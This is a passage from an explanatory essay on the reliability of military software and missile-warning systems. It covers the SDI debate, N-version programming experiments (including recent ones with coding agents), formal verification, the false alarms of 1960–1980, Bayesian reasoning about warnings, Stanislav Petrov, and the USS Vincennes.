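Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". On this view the software might happen to work, but nobody could have good grounds for expecting it to. Elsewhere in the essays he was less careful, and wrote that many computer scientists believed such systems could not be built at all. John McCarthy disputed this stronger claim in a July 1985 draft, *Computing for SDI*, objecting that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. That is true, but it hardly affects the argument about confidence, because a President deciding whether to rely on SDI would need to know that somebody had verified its software.

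The panel that Parnas had left, by then known as the Eastport Group, gave a more practical answer in December 1985. Its members agreed that nobody should trust one tightly coordinated program to run the whole defence, and they blamed the contractors for designing the weapons before the software. In their decentralised design, small groups of battle stations would find and attack targets largely on their own, with loose coordination between groups. Two stations might waste shots on the same missile, but the panel thought this acceptable because the programs would be simpler. If one station failed, the rest would carry on. Engineers could also test a few stations thoroughly and infer how hundreds would behave. Charles Seitz, a computer scientist on the panel, debated Parnas publicly that year, and Bowyer (2002) later used their presentations as the core of a course unit on safety-critical software.

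The decentralised design addresses some of Parnas's points, because smaller programs are easier to understand and a crash in one does less damage. But every station would still have to distinguish warheads from decoys that nobody had seen, so the specification would be as uncertain as before. Predicting how hundreds of stations would perform from the results of a few is also unreliable if they all run the same program, because a decoy that fools one will fool the others. The government ended SDI in 1993 without fielding the full defence, so the dispute was never settled in practice.

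### Programs that fail together

One answer to the problem of identical copies is *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write different programs from the same specification. The computer runs them all on the same input and uses the majority answer. Butler and Finelli give an example of three programs that each fail once in a million runs. If the programs fail independently, the chance that two or more fail on the same run is about three in a trillion, which is far lower than any test could establish directly.

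Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program from an aerospace company's specification, and told them not to discuss it with one another. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, check them against fifteen conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the output with that of a trusted reference program.

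Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 of the million cases. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

Some of the faults were simple mistakes. One student typed *i* instead of *j*, so the program took a coordinate from the wrong radar echo. This error caused only 1,297 failures in a million cases. A program with that failure rate has about a 77 per cent chance of passing 200 random tests.

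The shared faults were more subtle. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically valid but fails in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others and that different people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which they had already cleaned up after an earlier experiment. All the shared faults they found in a preliminary analysis involved students from both universities, so a common teacher did not explain them. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as the others.

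The experiment's result strictly applies to only one problem. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students who wrote them had less than a year of outside programming experience. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing their work. The original paper claimed only that designers could not calculate the benefit of voting by assuming that the versions fail independently. It did not deny that voting could help.

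Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by artificial intelligence. They gave the 1986 specification to coding agents, which are language models equipped with tools for writing and running software. Using 23 models and three programming languages, they obtained 48 versions that passed the 200 tests. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if versions failed independently. Many versions contained the same geometrical mistake. They computed the circle that passes through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

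Ron and colleagues still recommend voting, because the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad version, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average single version would have failed about 173 times. Voting does nothing when two of the three programs contain the same mistake, and the worst groups still failed 419 times. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern in 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. Mixing models helped more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

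Designers of a weapon system cannot measure how often very reliable programs fail together. Suppose two versions of a program share a fault that causes both to fail once in ten million hours. Butler and Finelli noted that engineers could test for a hundred years, probably see no joint failure, and conclude that the versions were independent. The engineers might then claim a reliability hundreds of times better than the true one. No feasible experiment can show that extremely reliable programs fail independently, although experiments like Knight and Leveson's can show that moderately reliable ones do not.

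### What a mathematical proof covers

*Formal verification* uses mathematical logic to prove that a program meets its specification for every possible input. It addresses the weakness of testing only selected inputs, because the proof covers 256 objects as well as 255. A proof would have exposed the student's misplaced *i* and the forgotten angle of 180 degrees, if the specification had defined a straight line correctly.

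In 1985 Parnas briefly considered mathematical proofs that programs are correct. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines that did neat mathematical tasks. He also doubted long proofs that only their authors had read, because even published mathematics contains mistakes. Both objections are somewhat weaker now. In 2009 an Australian team finished a proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls what all the others may do. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of code in the C programming language, and a computer checked every step of the proof. McCarthy's optimism seems more justified after seL4 than it did in 1985, although the kernel is tiny compared with the software that SDI would have needed.

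A proof cannot show that the specification is right. In the invented alarm program, the officers forgot to limit the count to ten minutes. A team could prove that the program sounds the alarm at the fifth missile since startup, and the alarm would still be false. Parnas thought a proof would be meaningless for SDI, even if the program's size were no obstacle, because there was no trustworthy specification. A proof also depends on assumptions about the machine. The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware worked and that the compiler correctly translated the code into machine instructions. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors, but the proof still does not cover a damaged chip or a false sensor reading.

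It would help to know how often such assumptions are wrong, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that someone had "proved" turned out to be false. Without such figures, it is hard to convert a proof into the failure rate that a safety requirement specifies. They suggested treating a proof as evidence that a program is perfect in some respect, and assigning a probability to that belief.

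Cost and age keep formal verification out of many military systems. Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that it is manageable only if engineers design the system with it in mind, which makes it hard to apply to software that has been growing for decades. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tried it on new and rebuilt software between 2012 and 2017 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme. Engineers put seL4 on an experimental Boeing helicopter that could fly without a pilot. Professional hackers, given control of one less critical part of its software, failed to reach the flight controls. That test was about deliberate intrusion, but the same barriers can stop an accidental fault in one program from corrupting another.

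DARPA's PROVERS program, which began in 2024, is meant to let ordinary engineers keep proofs up to date as they change the software, without needing a specialist in logic for every revision. As of 2026, military use of formal verification is still mostly confined to selected components, such as kernels and encryption code. No government has published a proof that covers a complete early-warning system. To write one, engineers would first need a definition of a missile attack, in terms of sensor readings, that covers every real attack and no harmless event.

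## False alarms raised by missile-warning computers

American warning satellites of the 1970s recognized a missile by comparing the heat of its motor with the heat of earlier Soviet launches. Other things on the ground and in the atmosphere look similar in the infrared, so officers had to sort through a steady supply of false indications. Engineers could have reduced these by making the satellites less sensitive, but the satellites might then have missed a real launch. The computers also produced false indications. NORAD told Senators Hart and Goldwater that its computers and communications equipment might send out false information two or three times a year (*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, 1980). Nobody had kept records of these faults before June 1980.

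### How officers judged a warning

Four command posts assessed warnings in 1980. NORAD's was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had its own in Nebraska. The other two were the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and its alternate in Maryland. When a sensor reported something, officers at the four posts held a telephone conference. Hart and Goldwater counted how often each of the three grades of conference took place.

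| Conference | Who took part | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers at the four posts | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers at the four posts | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers as well, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the President | 0 | 0 |

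The routine conferences dealt with harmless detections or sensors that somebody had moved or adjusted. Their number rose from about four a day to about twelve, and the senators did not explain the increase. At a threat assessment conference, officers could also order first steps to help their forces survive an attack. No missile attack conference had ever taken place.

The GAO report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. But the White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, ranks the event below a threat assessment conference, so the senators' figure of four is probably right.

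Counts for earlier years depend heavily on what people chose to call a false alarm. In March 1978, President Carter's national security adviser, Brzezinski, told him in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (1978) that there had been seven false alarms since BMEWS began operating in 1960. Three months later, Brzezinski's military assistant, Odom, recorded that year's third threat assessment conference in *Daily Report Item* (1978). It lasted seven minutes and ended when NORAD found a computer error in one of its radar systems.

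Some of the serious conferences followed the detection of a real object. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, during a submarine exercise. Early in a missile's flight, a computer can estimate only a range of possible impact points, called a fan. Odom (1980) noted in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one missile's fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

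The alarm of 3 October 1979 is harder to classify. At four in the morning, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, indicated that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off the coast. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described listening on the telephone as NORAD repeated that it had high confidence in the system, and wondering how to use the four or five minutes he had left. Under the rules, the Pentagon's duty officer should have called a different kind of conference, which would have included the Secretary of Defense. He considered doing so but held off because no second radar had confirmed the missile and the predicted time of impact was passing.

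Hart and Goldwater, and later GAO, attributed this alarm to a rocket body falling out of orbit. Two days after the event, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that further investigation had made a falling object look less probable. He may have written before the analysis was finished. But he also pointed out that the software was supposed to distinguish falling objects from missiles, so if the official explanation is right, the program failed too.

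### The Moon over Thule, October 1960

On 5 October 1960, the BMEWS radar at Thule, Greenland, detected the Moon rising over Norway and reported it as a missile attack. The site had been in service for four days. According to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, NORAD headquarters received word that the radar had detected dozens of incoming Soviet missiles.

According to the usual explanation, a radar can mistake the Moon for a missile because of how it measures distance. It sends out a pulse and times the echo. An echo from a missile 3,000 kilometres away returns in a fiftieth of a second, but one from the Moon, about 384,000 kilometres away, takes roughly 2.6 seconds. By then the radar has sent out many more pulses. If the computer matches the Moon's echo with the latest pulse instead of the one that caused it, it will calculate a distance of perhaps a few thousand kilometres,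 which is plausible for a missile.

On this account, the equipment worked as designed. It received a real echo and processed it by its rules, but the rules did not cover echoes from so far away. This looks like a specification error, and it is hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen an echo from the Moon.

Accounts differ on how seriously people took the report. Gulf News, citing the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, says that NORAD went to its maximum level of alert. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says that people quickly understood the report was false. Both could be true, since raising an alert takes only a moment.

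NORAD could not check the radar against a satellite, because the United States did not yet have infrared warning satellites in service. In a widely repeated story, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, asked where Nikita Khrushchev was. The Soviet leader was in New York for a United Nations meeting and seemed unlikely to have ordered an attack while he was there. This was good reasoning, but NORAD could not rely on having similar evidence during the next alarm.

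Once the cause was known, it was easy to deal with in principle, because astronomers can predict the Moon's position and a program can ignore echoes that match its direction and distance. In October 1960, Thule still lacked the tracking radar that was meant to help filter out such reports.

### A simulated attack on the live screens, November 1979

By the late 1970s the warnings went through a much larger computer system in Cheyenne Mountain, called 427M. GAO counted 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions in it. One part handled external messages, another processed the warnings, and a third tracked satellites. NORAD tested new software on this system while also using it to watch for missiles. Its officers knew this was risky and had recommended a separate computer for tests, but they told Hart at a briefing that they had been turned down for lack of funds.

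On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack passed from a software test into the live warning display. Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote an account of what followed, which Odom (1979) forwarded for the President in *NORAD False Alarm*. The computers automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's screens showed a mass raid, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, and the operators saw no immediate sign that it was false.

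SAC and the Pentagon command post also received data directly from some of the sensors. Within a minute, officers there noticed that the two sets of data disagreed. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars used to detect submarine-launched missiles had picked up nothing. A threat assessment conference concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was not real.

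By that time, ten fighters had taken off to defend North America. The President's airborne command post, a converted airliner from which he could direct a nuclear war, had also taken off without him. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no US nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown's version deserves more weight because he had access to the records and was writing a secret report within two weeks of the event. However, he had an interest in reassuring the President, and his memorandum suggests points to make to the press.

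Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the data came from a software test and somehow reached the live display. NORAD spent four months trying to find out how. In March, its commander wrote to the Air Force Chief of Staff that the last test had failed to reproduce the exact fault (Hartinger, 1980). He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused the error.

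Brown had been more confident in November, when he told Carter that a new rule had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence. The rule barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. This would certainly reduce the risk, but nobody knew how the data had got through, so it was too early to say the risk had been eliminated.

In September 1980, NORAD opened a separate test centre in Colorado Springs, at a cost of $16 million, and moved software testing out of the mountain. The tests then ran on different machines, so simulated attacks could no longer leak into the live display, whatever route they had taken before. NORAD's officers had asked for much the same arrangement before the alarm.

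The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the episode was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought Brezhnev had a point. He wrote privately that such false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

### A message full of zeros, June 1980

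NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to confirm that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros in the fields for the number of missiles launched from submarines or from land.

A device called a multiplexer took the results from the warning computers and arranged them into messages for transmission. In the summer of 1980, one of its integrated circuits, which cost 46 cents, began to fail intermittently, replacing some 0s with 2s. The errors appeared in random numbers and went to random command posts. NORAD's own screens stayed correct because they got their data by another route, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending to everyone else.

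The first sign of trouble came on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, as Brown later told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Nobody alerted any forces, but NORAD began to look for the fault.

False warnings appeared again in the early hours of 3 June. SAC's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines, and seconds later it showed 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Within two minutes, SAC's duty controller nevertheless ordered bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared and the crews shut the engines down. Six minutes after the first false number, the screen showed 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by BMEWS. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's screen also began to show an attack, and at one point it listed 220 land-based missiles as having already landed.

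Hart and Goldwater found that the officers had three reasons to disbelieve their screens: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any sequence expected in a real attack, and each command post was seeing different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to close the matter and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But this grade of conference required an airborne command post in the Pacific to prepare for take-off. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and the National Security Archive reports that it stayed up for several hours.

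The warning may have come closer to reaching the President by telephone that night than through the command posts. Robert Gates, who had worked for Brzezinski and later became Secretary of Defense, wrote in his memoirs that Odom called Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 missiles, then called again to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States would have to strike back. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed nothing.

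In 2012 the National Security Archive dated this call to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date seems more likely, because Hart and Goldwater put the June alarm at about 2:26 a.m. and 2,200 is the sort of number the faulty circuit would produce. The story is second-hand, but if it is right, the officers at the screens doubted the attack from the start, while the man about to advise the President, who had only the numbers Odom gave him by telephone, believed it was real.

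The day after the alarm, nobody could yet explain it. Brzezinski (1980), in *Missile Warning Incident*, told Carter that the unanswered questions had disturbed the Defense Department enough for it to appoint a panel of experts. NORAD's programmers installed software to catch the error if it came back, and NORAD set up its computers as they had been on 3 June to try to reproduce it. The error recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. The new software failed to stop the false messages, SAC's screen filled with missiles, and the crews started their engines again.

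NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. Contractors and laboratories examined the circuit, ruled out tarnish on its pins as the cause, and concluded that the circuit itself was at fault. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get it to fail again in tests, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Intermittent faults can be hard to reproduce, so the finding is plausible, but it rests partly on eliminating other causes.

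### Why nothing caught the twos

Cheap parts eventually fail, but GAO attributed the June false alarms to software that did not adequately check outgoing messages. The standard checks were neither new nor difficult.

In binary, 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010, so a circuit that gets one digit wrong can turn either number into the other. A *parity* check catches such errors. The sender adds an extra digit to each character so that the number of 1s is always even. The character 0000 has no 1s, so the extra digit is 0. If a fault changes the character to 0010, the receiver counts one 1, an odd number, and rejects it. Two wrong digits in the same character would go undetected because the number of 1s would still be even.

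A *cyclic redundancy check* covers the whole message. The sender treats the message as one long binary number, uses a simplified kind of arithmetic to divide it by a number agreed beforehand, and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division. If the message changed in transit, the remainders will almost certainly differ.

A cyclic redundancy check cannot detect an error that occurs before the remainder is calculated. If the equipment calculates the remainder after the multiplexer has inserted a 2, the remainder will match the false message and the receiver will accept it. The calculation therefore has to start in the computer that holds the true count, before the message reaches any device that might alter it. After the June alarms, NORAD added parity and cyclic redundancy checks across the whole link. It also wrote programs to trace each message through every stage of preparation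 and compare the output with the input.

The format of the test message made matters worse. The message, meant to show that the line was working, was a real warning with the numbers left at zero, so a single wrong digit could turn it into a report that two missiles had been launched. NORAD replaced it with an ordinary communications test that had no place for a number of missiles. A new alarm in NORAD's own command post would sound if the equipment sent out a message with numbers in it, and a new display there showed officers what the other posts were receiving.

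SAC changed its rules too. Its duty officer previously had to alert the crews at any indication of attack. According to the NORAD talking paper *3/6 June False Indications*, SAC would now wait until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or data directly from the sensors supported it. Waiting reduces needless alerts but uses up time that the bombers might need to escape, which is why Hart and Goldwater had defended the early engine starts as prudent.

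### Computers unsuited to the job

Much of the 427M system ran on computers that NORAD had not wanted. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff directed NORAD to use the standard machines and software of WWMCCS, the worldwide command network. Designers had not built these for the *real-time* work that missile warning requires, in which the computer has to keep up with data that arrives continuously.

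GAO reported that the machines had too little capacity, so NORAD postponed 49 specific missile-warning requirements indefinitely. Its programmers spent nearly $3 million a year, about a quarter of the software budget, making the standard software respond fast enough. To save computing time, they used less accurate methods to track most of the 4,000 or more objects in orbit. The system was due to enter service in 1976 but was delayed by five years. According to GAO, the Air Force accepted it despite its deficiencies in September 1979, two months before the simulated attack appeared on the screens.

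The rest of WWMCCS also had a poor reputation. A 1981 newspaper report, *U.S. early warning system 'a $15 billion bungle'*, described an official document that found the Pentagon had bought the wrong computers in the late 1960s and that they still failed chronically. Officials told the reporter that the network had failed in every military crisis of the previous ten years. That claim is sweeping and its sources are unnamed, but the document's criticism of the choice of computers agrees with what GAO's auditors had been reporting since 1978.

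John Bradley, an engineer who had worked on WWMCCS, lost his job after reporting that its computers were unreliable. Neither the timing nor GAO's findings prove that his employers fired him for the report, but the findings do make it hard to reject the substance of his complaint. Whatever the employer's reasons, removing an engineer after he reports a fault can discourage his colleagues from reporting others.

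GAO blamed the WWMCCS computers and management split among several offices for the delays and missing capabilities. It traced the false alarms to faulty procedures and poor checks on messages, which would have let a faster computer transmit the twos too.

Senators Hart and Goldwater disagreed with GAO's auditors about why NORAD had such old equipment. The senators blamed the federal rules for buying computers, which were the same for missile warning as for payroll and could delay an improvement by five to seven years. GAO compared the dates and found that buying the 427M equipment had taken 34 months, which was normal. The delay came afterwards, mostly from getting the software to work on the machines. GAO had the better evidence, and its explanation also accounts for the quarter of the software budget spent making the standard programs run faster.

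### Whether the safeguards worked

Hart and Goldwater thought that the system as a whole had worked. In their view, electronic parts had produced false information, but people had recognized it, and the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. Brown drew a similar lesson from the 1979 alarm, writing that the system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". But GAO's 1981 report said that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. Bowsher, the head of GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

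There is a strong but limited case for the senators' view. In both 1979 and 1980, officers doubted the attack within minutes and no missile attack conference took place. They had good reason to doubt it, because the warning satellites and the newer submarine-warning radars sent their data straight to all four command posts as well as through NORAD's computers. When those computers went wrong, SAC and the Pentagon still had data that had not passed through them. This direct route was an important addition to dual phenomenology, since having two kinds of sensor would have helped little if one faulty computer had reported on both.

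On 3 June, SAC could see that the satellites had detected no launches. But BMEWS and the other sensors sent their data only to NORAD, so SAC had no direct way to check the claim that BMEWS had detected 2,020 missiles, other than by telephone.

Those who take the opposing view point out that some of the errors came from safeguards and tests. The line-check message was meant to make sure that a real warning would get through, and the simulated attack was part of testing the warning software. The program that was supposed to catch the faulty messages missed them on 6 June, and a conference called to end an alarm led to an aircraft taking off. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, has built a theory of accidents partly on these cases. An engineer could reasonably worry about them too, because each repair dealt with the last failure and the next one came from a source nobody had been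 watching.

Hart and Goldwater had more concerns than their conclusion suggests. They noticed an air of confusion at the command posts after everyone had agreed that the data were false, and wondered whether the officers could have handled a real attack that came just after stray data. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might cause people to ignore a real one.

The successes are too few to prove much. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 147 display conferences about possible threats and apparently misjudged none of them badly. If all 147 were equally difficult and independent, which they were not, the earlier formula for failure-free tests would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, an error rate above about 2 per cent. At 1979's pace, that rate would mean one or two serious misjudgements a year. The true rate was surely much lower, given the quiet years before,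 but most of the 147 conferences were easy. Only four events in the eighteen months were serious enough for a threat assessment conference, and none took place while American and Soviet forces were fighting or about to fight.

The senators were right that people caught these errors, largely because of the direct lines from the sensors. But I don't think this answers their critics, who were right that nobody had predicted the errors and that catching them in peacetime is weak evidence of how officers would judge a similar warning in a crisis.

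### Reliability since 1980

Bowsher testified in 1985 that NORAD had dealt with the causes of the 1979 and 1980 failures but that "false events have not stopped". He also said that NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts processed data differently, so they could produce different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had recognized this problem in 1980, but about half of the differences remained five years later. The Soviet Union had similar trouble with its own equipment, and in September 1983 its satellites falsely reported an American attack.

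Replacing the computers took far longer than planned. In 1982 the Pentagon promised new ones by 1987, but by 1985 the date had moved to 1992 at the earliest. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that after almost eight years of development, none of the five modernization programmes had a phase in operation. Two years later, GAO's *Modernization Costs for NORAD's Computers Understated* put the cost at least $360 million above the figure given to Congress. The Air Force was also postponing some requirements to stay within its near-term budget and schedule, much as NORAD had done with 427M.

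Less is public about the present system than about the one that failed in 1980. The United States has not published a count of false warnings or alert conferences for 2025 or 2026 comparable to Hart and Goldwater's. In 2025 the Space Force was still working on a new generation of infrared warning satellites and new ground software to process their data. Better satellites should distinguish missiles from other sources of heat more reliably. They would not prevent faults in the equipment that turns a correct missile count into a message, and outsiders have no figures for how often such faults still happen.

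## How people respond to a computer's warning

In 1979 and 1980, American officers correctly disbelieved the missile warnings on their screens within minutes. Almost every missile warning in peacetime is false, however, so an officer who disbelieved all of them would nearly always be right but would also dismiss a warning of a real attack. To judge how well people check a computer, it helps to know first how much they should believe it.

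### What an alarm should make an officer believe

A hypothetical warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises one false alarm every 10,000 hours, or roughly every fourteen months. If the chance that an attack begins in any given hour of a quiet period is one in 10 million, then over 10 million hours the system will raise about 1,000 false alarms and probably one true one. An officer who hears the alarm should therefore put the chance of an attack at about one in a thousand.

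Suppose that two nuclear powers are close to war, and the chance of an attack in a given hour is one in 1,000. In 10,000 hours there would be ten attacks, and the system would detect nearly all of them and still give only one false alarm. About ten alarms in eleven would be true, so the officer, with the same equipment and the same display as before, should put the chance of an attack at about 91 per cent.

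This is an application of Bayes's rule, a theorem about how to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. If *p* is the chance of an attack before the alarm, then:

chance of an attack after the alarm = 0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.0001(1 − *p*))

The rule is easier to use with odds. An alarm is 9,900 times as likely in an hour with an attack as in an hour without one (0.99 divided by 0.0001), so it multiplies the odds of an attack by 9,900. In the quiet period, the odds start at about one to 10 million, so an alarm raises them to only about one to 1,000. A second sensor with the same accuracy multiplies the odds by 9,900 again if it also detects an attack, and divides them by about 100 if it detects nothing.

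| Evidence | Chance of attack in a quiet period | Chance of attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm yet | 0.00001% | 0.1% |
| One sensor raises an alarm | 0.1% | 91% |
| A second, independent sensor agrees | 91% | 99.999% |
| The second sensor detects nothing | 0.001% | 9% |

The last two rows give rough estimates of the value of dual phenomenology. These estimates hold only if the two sensors fail independently and the second has had time to detect the attack.

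Nobody knows the true chance of an attack in a given hour, so an officer has to guess it from the news, intelligence reports and his superiors' mood. That guess matters as much as anything on the screen. False alarms may also become more common in a crisis, because forces are moving and crews are adjusting their equipment. If the false-alarm rate rises tenfold, to one in 1,000 hours, the chance that an alarm in the crisis example is real is only about 50 per cent. An officer who still assumes the peacetime rate will be far too confident that an attack is under way.

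### Stanislav Petrov and the alarm of September 1983

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 came during a tense period. On 1 September, the Soviet military had shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. NATO was about to deploy new missiles in West Germany that could reach the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes, and Soviet intelligence had spent two years looking for signs of a surprise attack.

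The Soviet Union's new warning satellites, called Oko, followed elongated orbits and viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rocket's flame would stand out against the blackness of space. That night, the Sun, a satellite and some high clouds lined up so that the clouds reflected sunlight into the sensor, and the system reported missile launches. Petrov told TIME that it was as though a child playing with a vanity mirror had happened to catch the centre of the system's eye. The investigation took six months. Engineers later guarded against the problem by comparing the readings with those of a satellite in a different orbit, high above the equator.

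Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces, was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the satellites' control centre near Moscow. In the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he described a siren breaking the silence shortly after midnight and the word "LAUNCH" lighting up the command post. According to the Sun Journal, 80 technicians and 40 officers jumped up and looked towards him, and he shouted into an intercom for them to sit down and get back to work. The computers first reported one missile from the United States, then four more.

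Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the alarm. His training had taught him to expect an American first strike with hundreds of missiles, which would destroy the Soviet weapons before anyone could use them, so an attack with only five made no sense to him. He also thought the satellite system was too new to trust completely. The ground radars had found nothing after several minutes. And he had "a funny feeling" in his gut, as he told the *Washington Post* in an interview quoted in Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*.

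The small number of missiles was good evidence that the alarm was false. Suppose that only one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few missiles, while a false alarm would usually show just a few. Then the count of five cuts the odds of an attack a hundredfold, and in the crisis example the probability drops from 91 per cent to about 9. But the assumption about American plans could be wrong, because the United States might have begun with a handful of missiles to destroy Soviet command posts before anyone could give an order.

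The lack of radar detections was less useful, because missiles from the United States would at first have been below the radars' horizon. It became informative only once the missiles should have come into view, and by then much of the time for a decision would have passed.

Petrov, whom headlines have credited with saving the world, had no power to launch a missile. His job was to watch the satellite system and tell his superiors if it detected an attack. They would have had to consider the report, and the country's leaders would have had to decide how to respond. But he told BBC News that if he had reported a strike, "nobody would have said a word against it".

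Accounts differ on what Petrov did with the alarm. TIME writes that he told his commanders it was false, while others say he did not pass on a report he believed to be wrong. The difference matters because in the first version his superiors knew about the alarm and could have questioned him. General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, later confirmed that the incident took place and that Petrov acted correctly, so Petrov is not the only source for the false alarm.

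The evidence for his reasoning at the time comes mostly from his own accounts, which vary. He told TIME that he had not wanted to be responsible for starting a third world war. In the 2015 interview, he said he had had no time to think about that. Both versions may be honest, since he was recalling a few frightening minutes many years later. But decades of being asked for his reasons may have partly shaped the tidy list he gave.

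He also recalled in 2015 that he had thought the odds of a real attack were 50/50. If so, he was much less sure than the usual story suggests, and calling the alarm false was a gamble. The most accurate report would have been that the satellites had detected five missiles, that nothing had confirmed them and that he thought the odds were about even. A duty officer can't give that answer under a procedure that only lets him report whether there is an attack.

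### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

Five years after Petrov correctly doubted his computer, the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* acted on a belief that contradicted the correct data on their screens. On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the ship fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed the flight's last seven minutes using data tapes from Aegis, the system of radar, computers and displays that tracked targets for the USS *Vincennes*. The ship was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both civilian and military aircraft used. The ship's crew labeled the airliner "unidentified assumed hostile".

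Aircraft carry a transponder, which answers a radio query with a code. Flight 655 was sending the code the control tower had assigned to it, in a mode that civilian aircraft use. But an operator on *Vincennes* briefly read a military-mode code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced an F-14. He had aimed the query at the area around the airfield, and the equipment kept querying that area as the aircraft moved unless he adjusted it by hand. Radio signals were travelling unusually far over the sea that day, so he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The investigators thought this plausible but could not confirm it.

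The ship warned the aircraft repeatedly on two distress frequencies and got no answer. Captain Will Rogers had planned to fire at a range of 20 nautical miles, but he held off because his crew had not detected electronic emissions that would have suggested an attack. When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, a petty officer who relayed information about air targets began to report that it was losing height. He kept repeating this over the ship's internal circuit, eventually shouting. Rogers decided to fire within about 20 to 30 seconds of the first such report.

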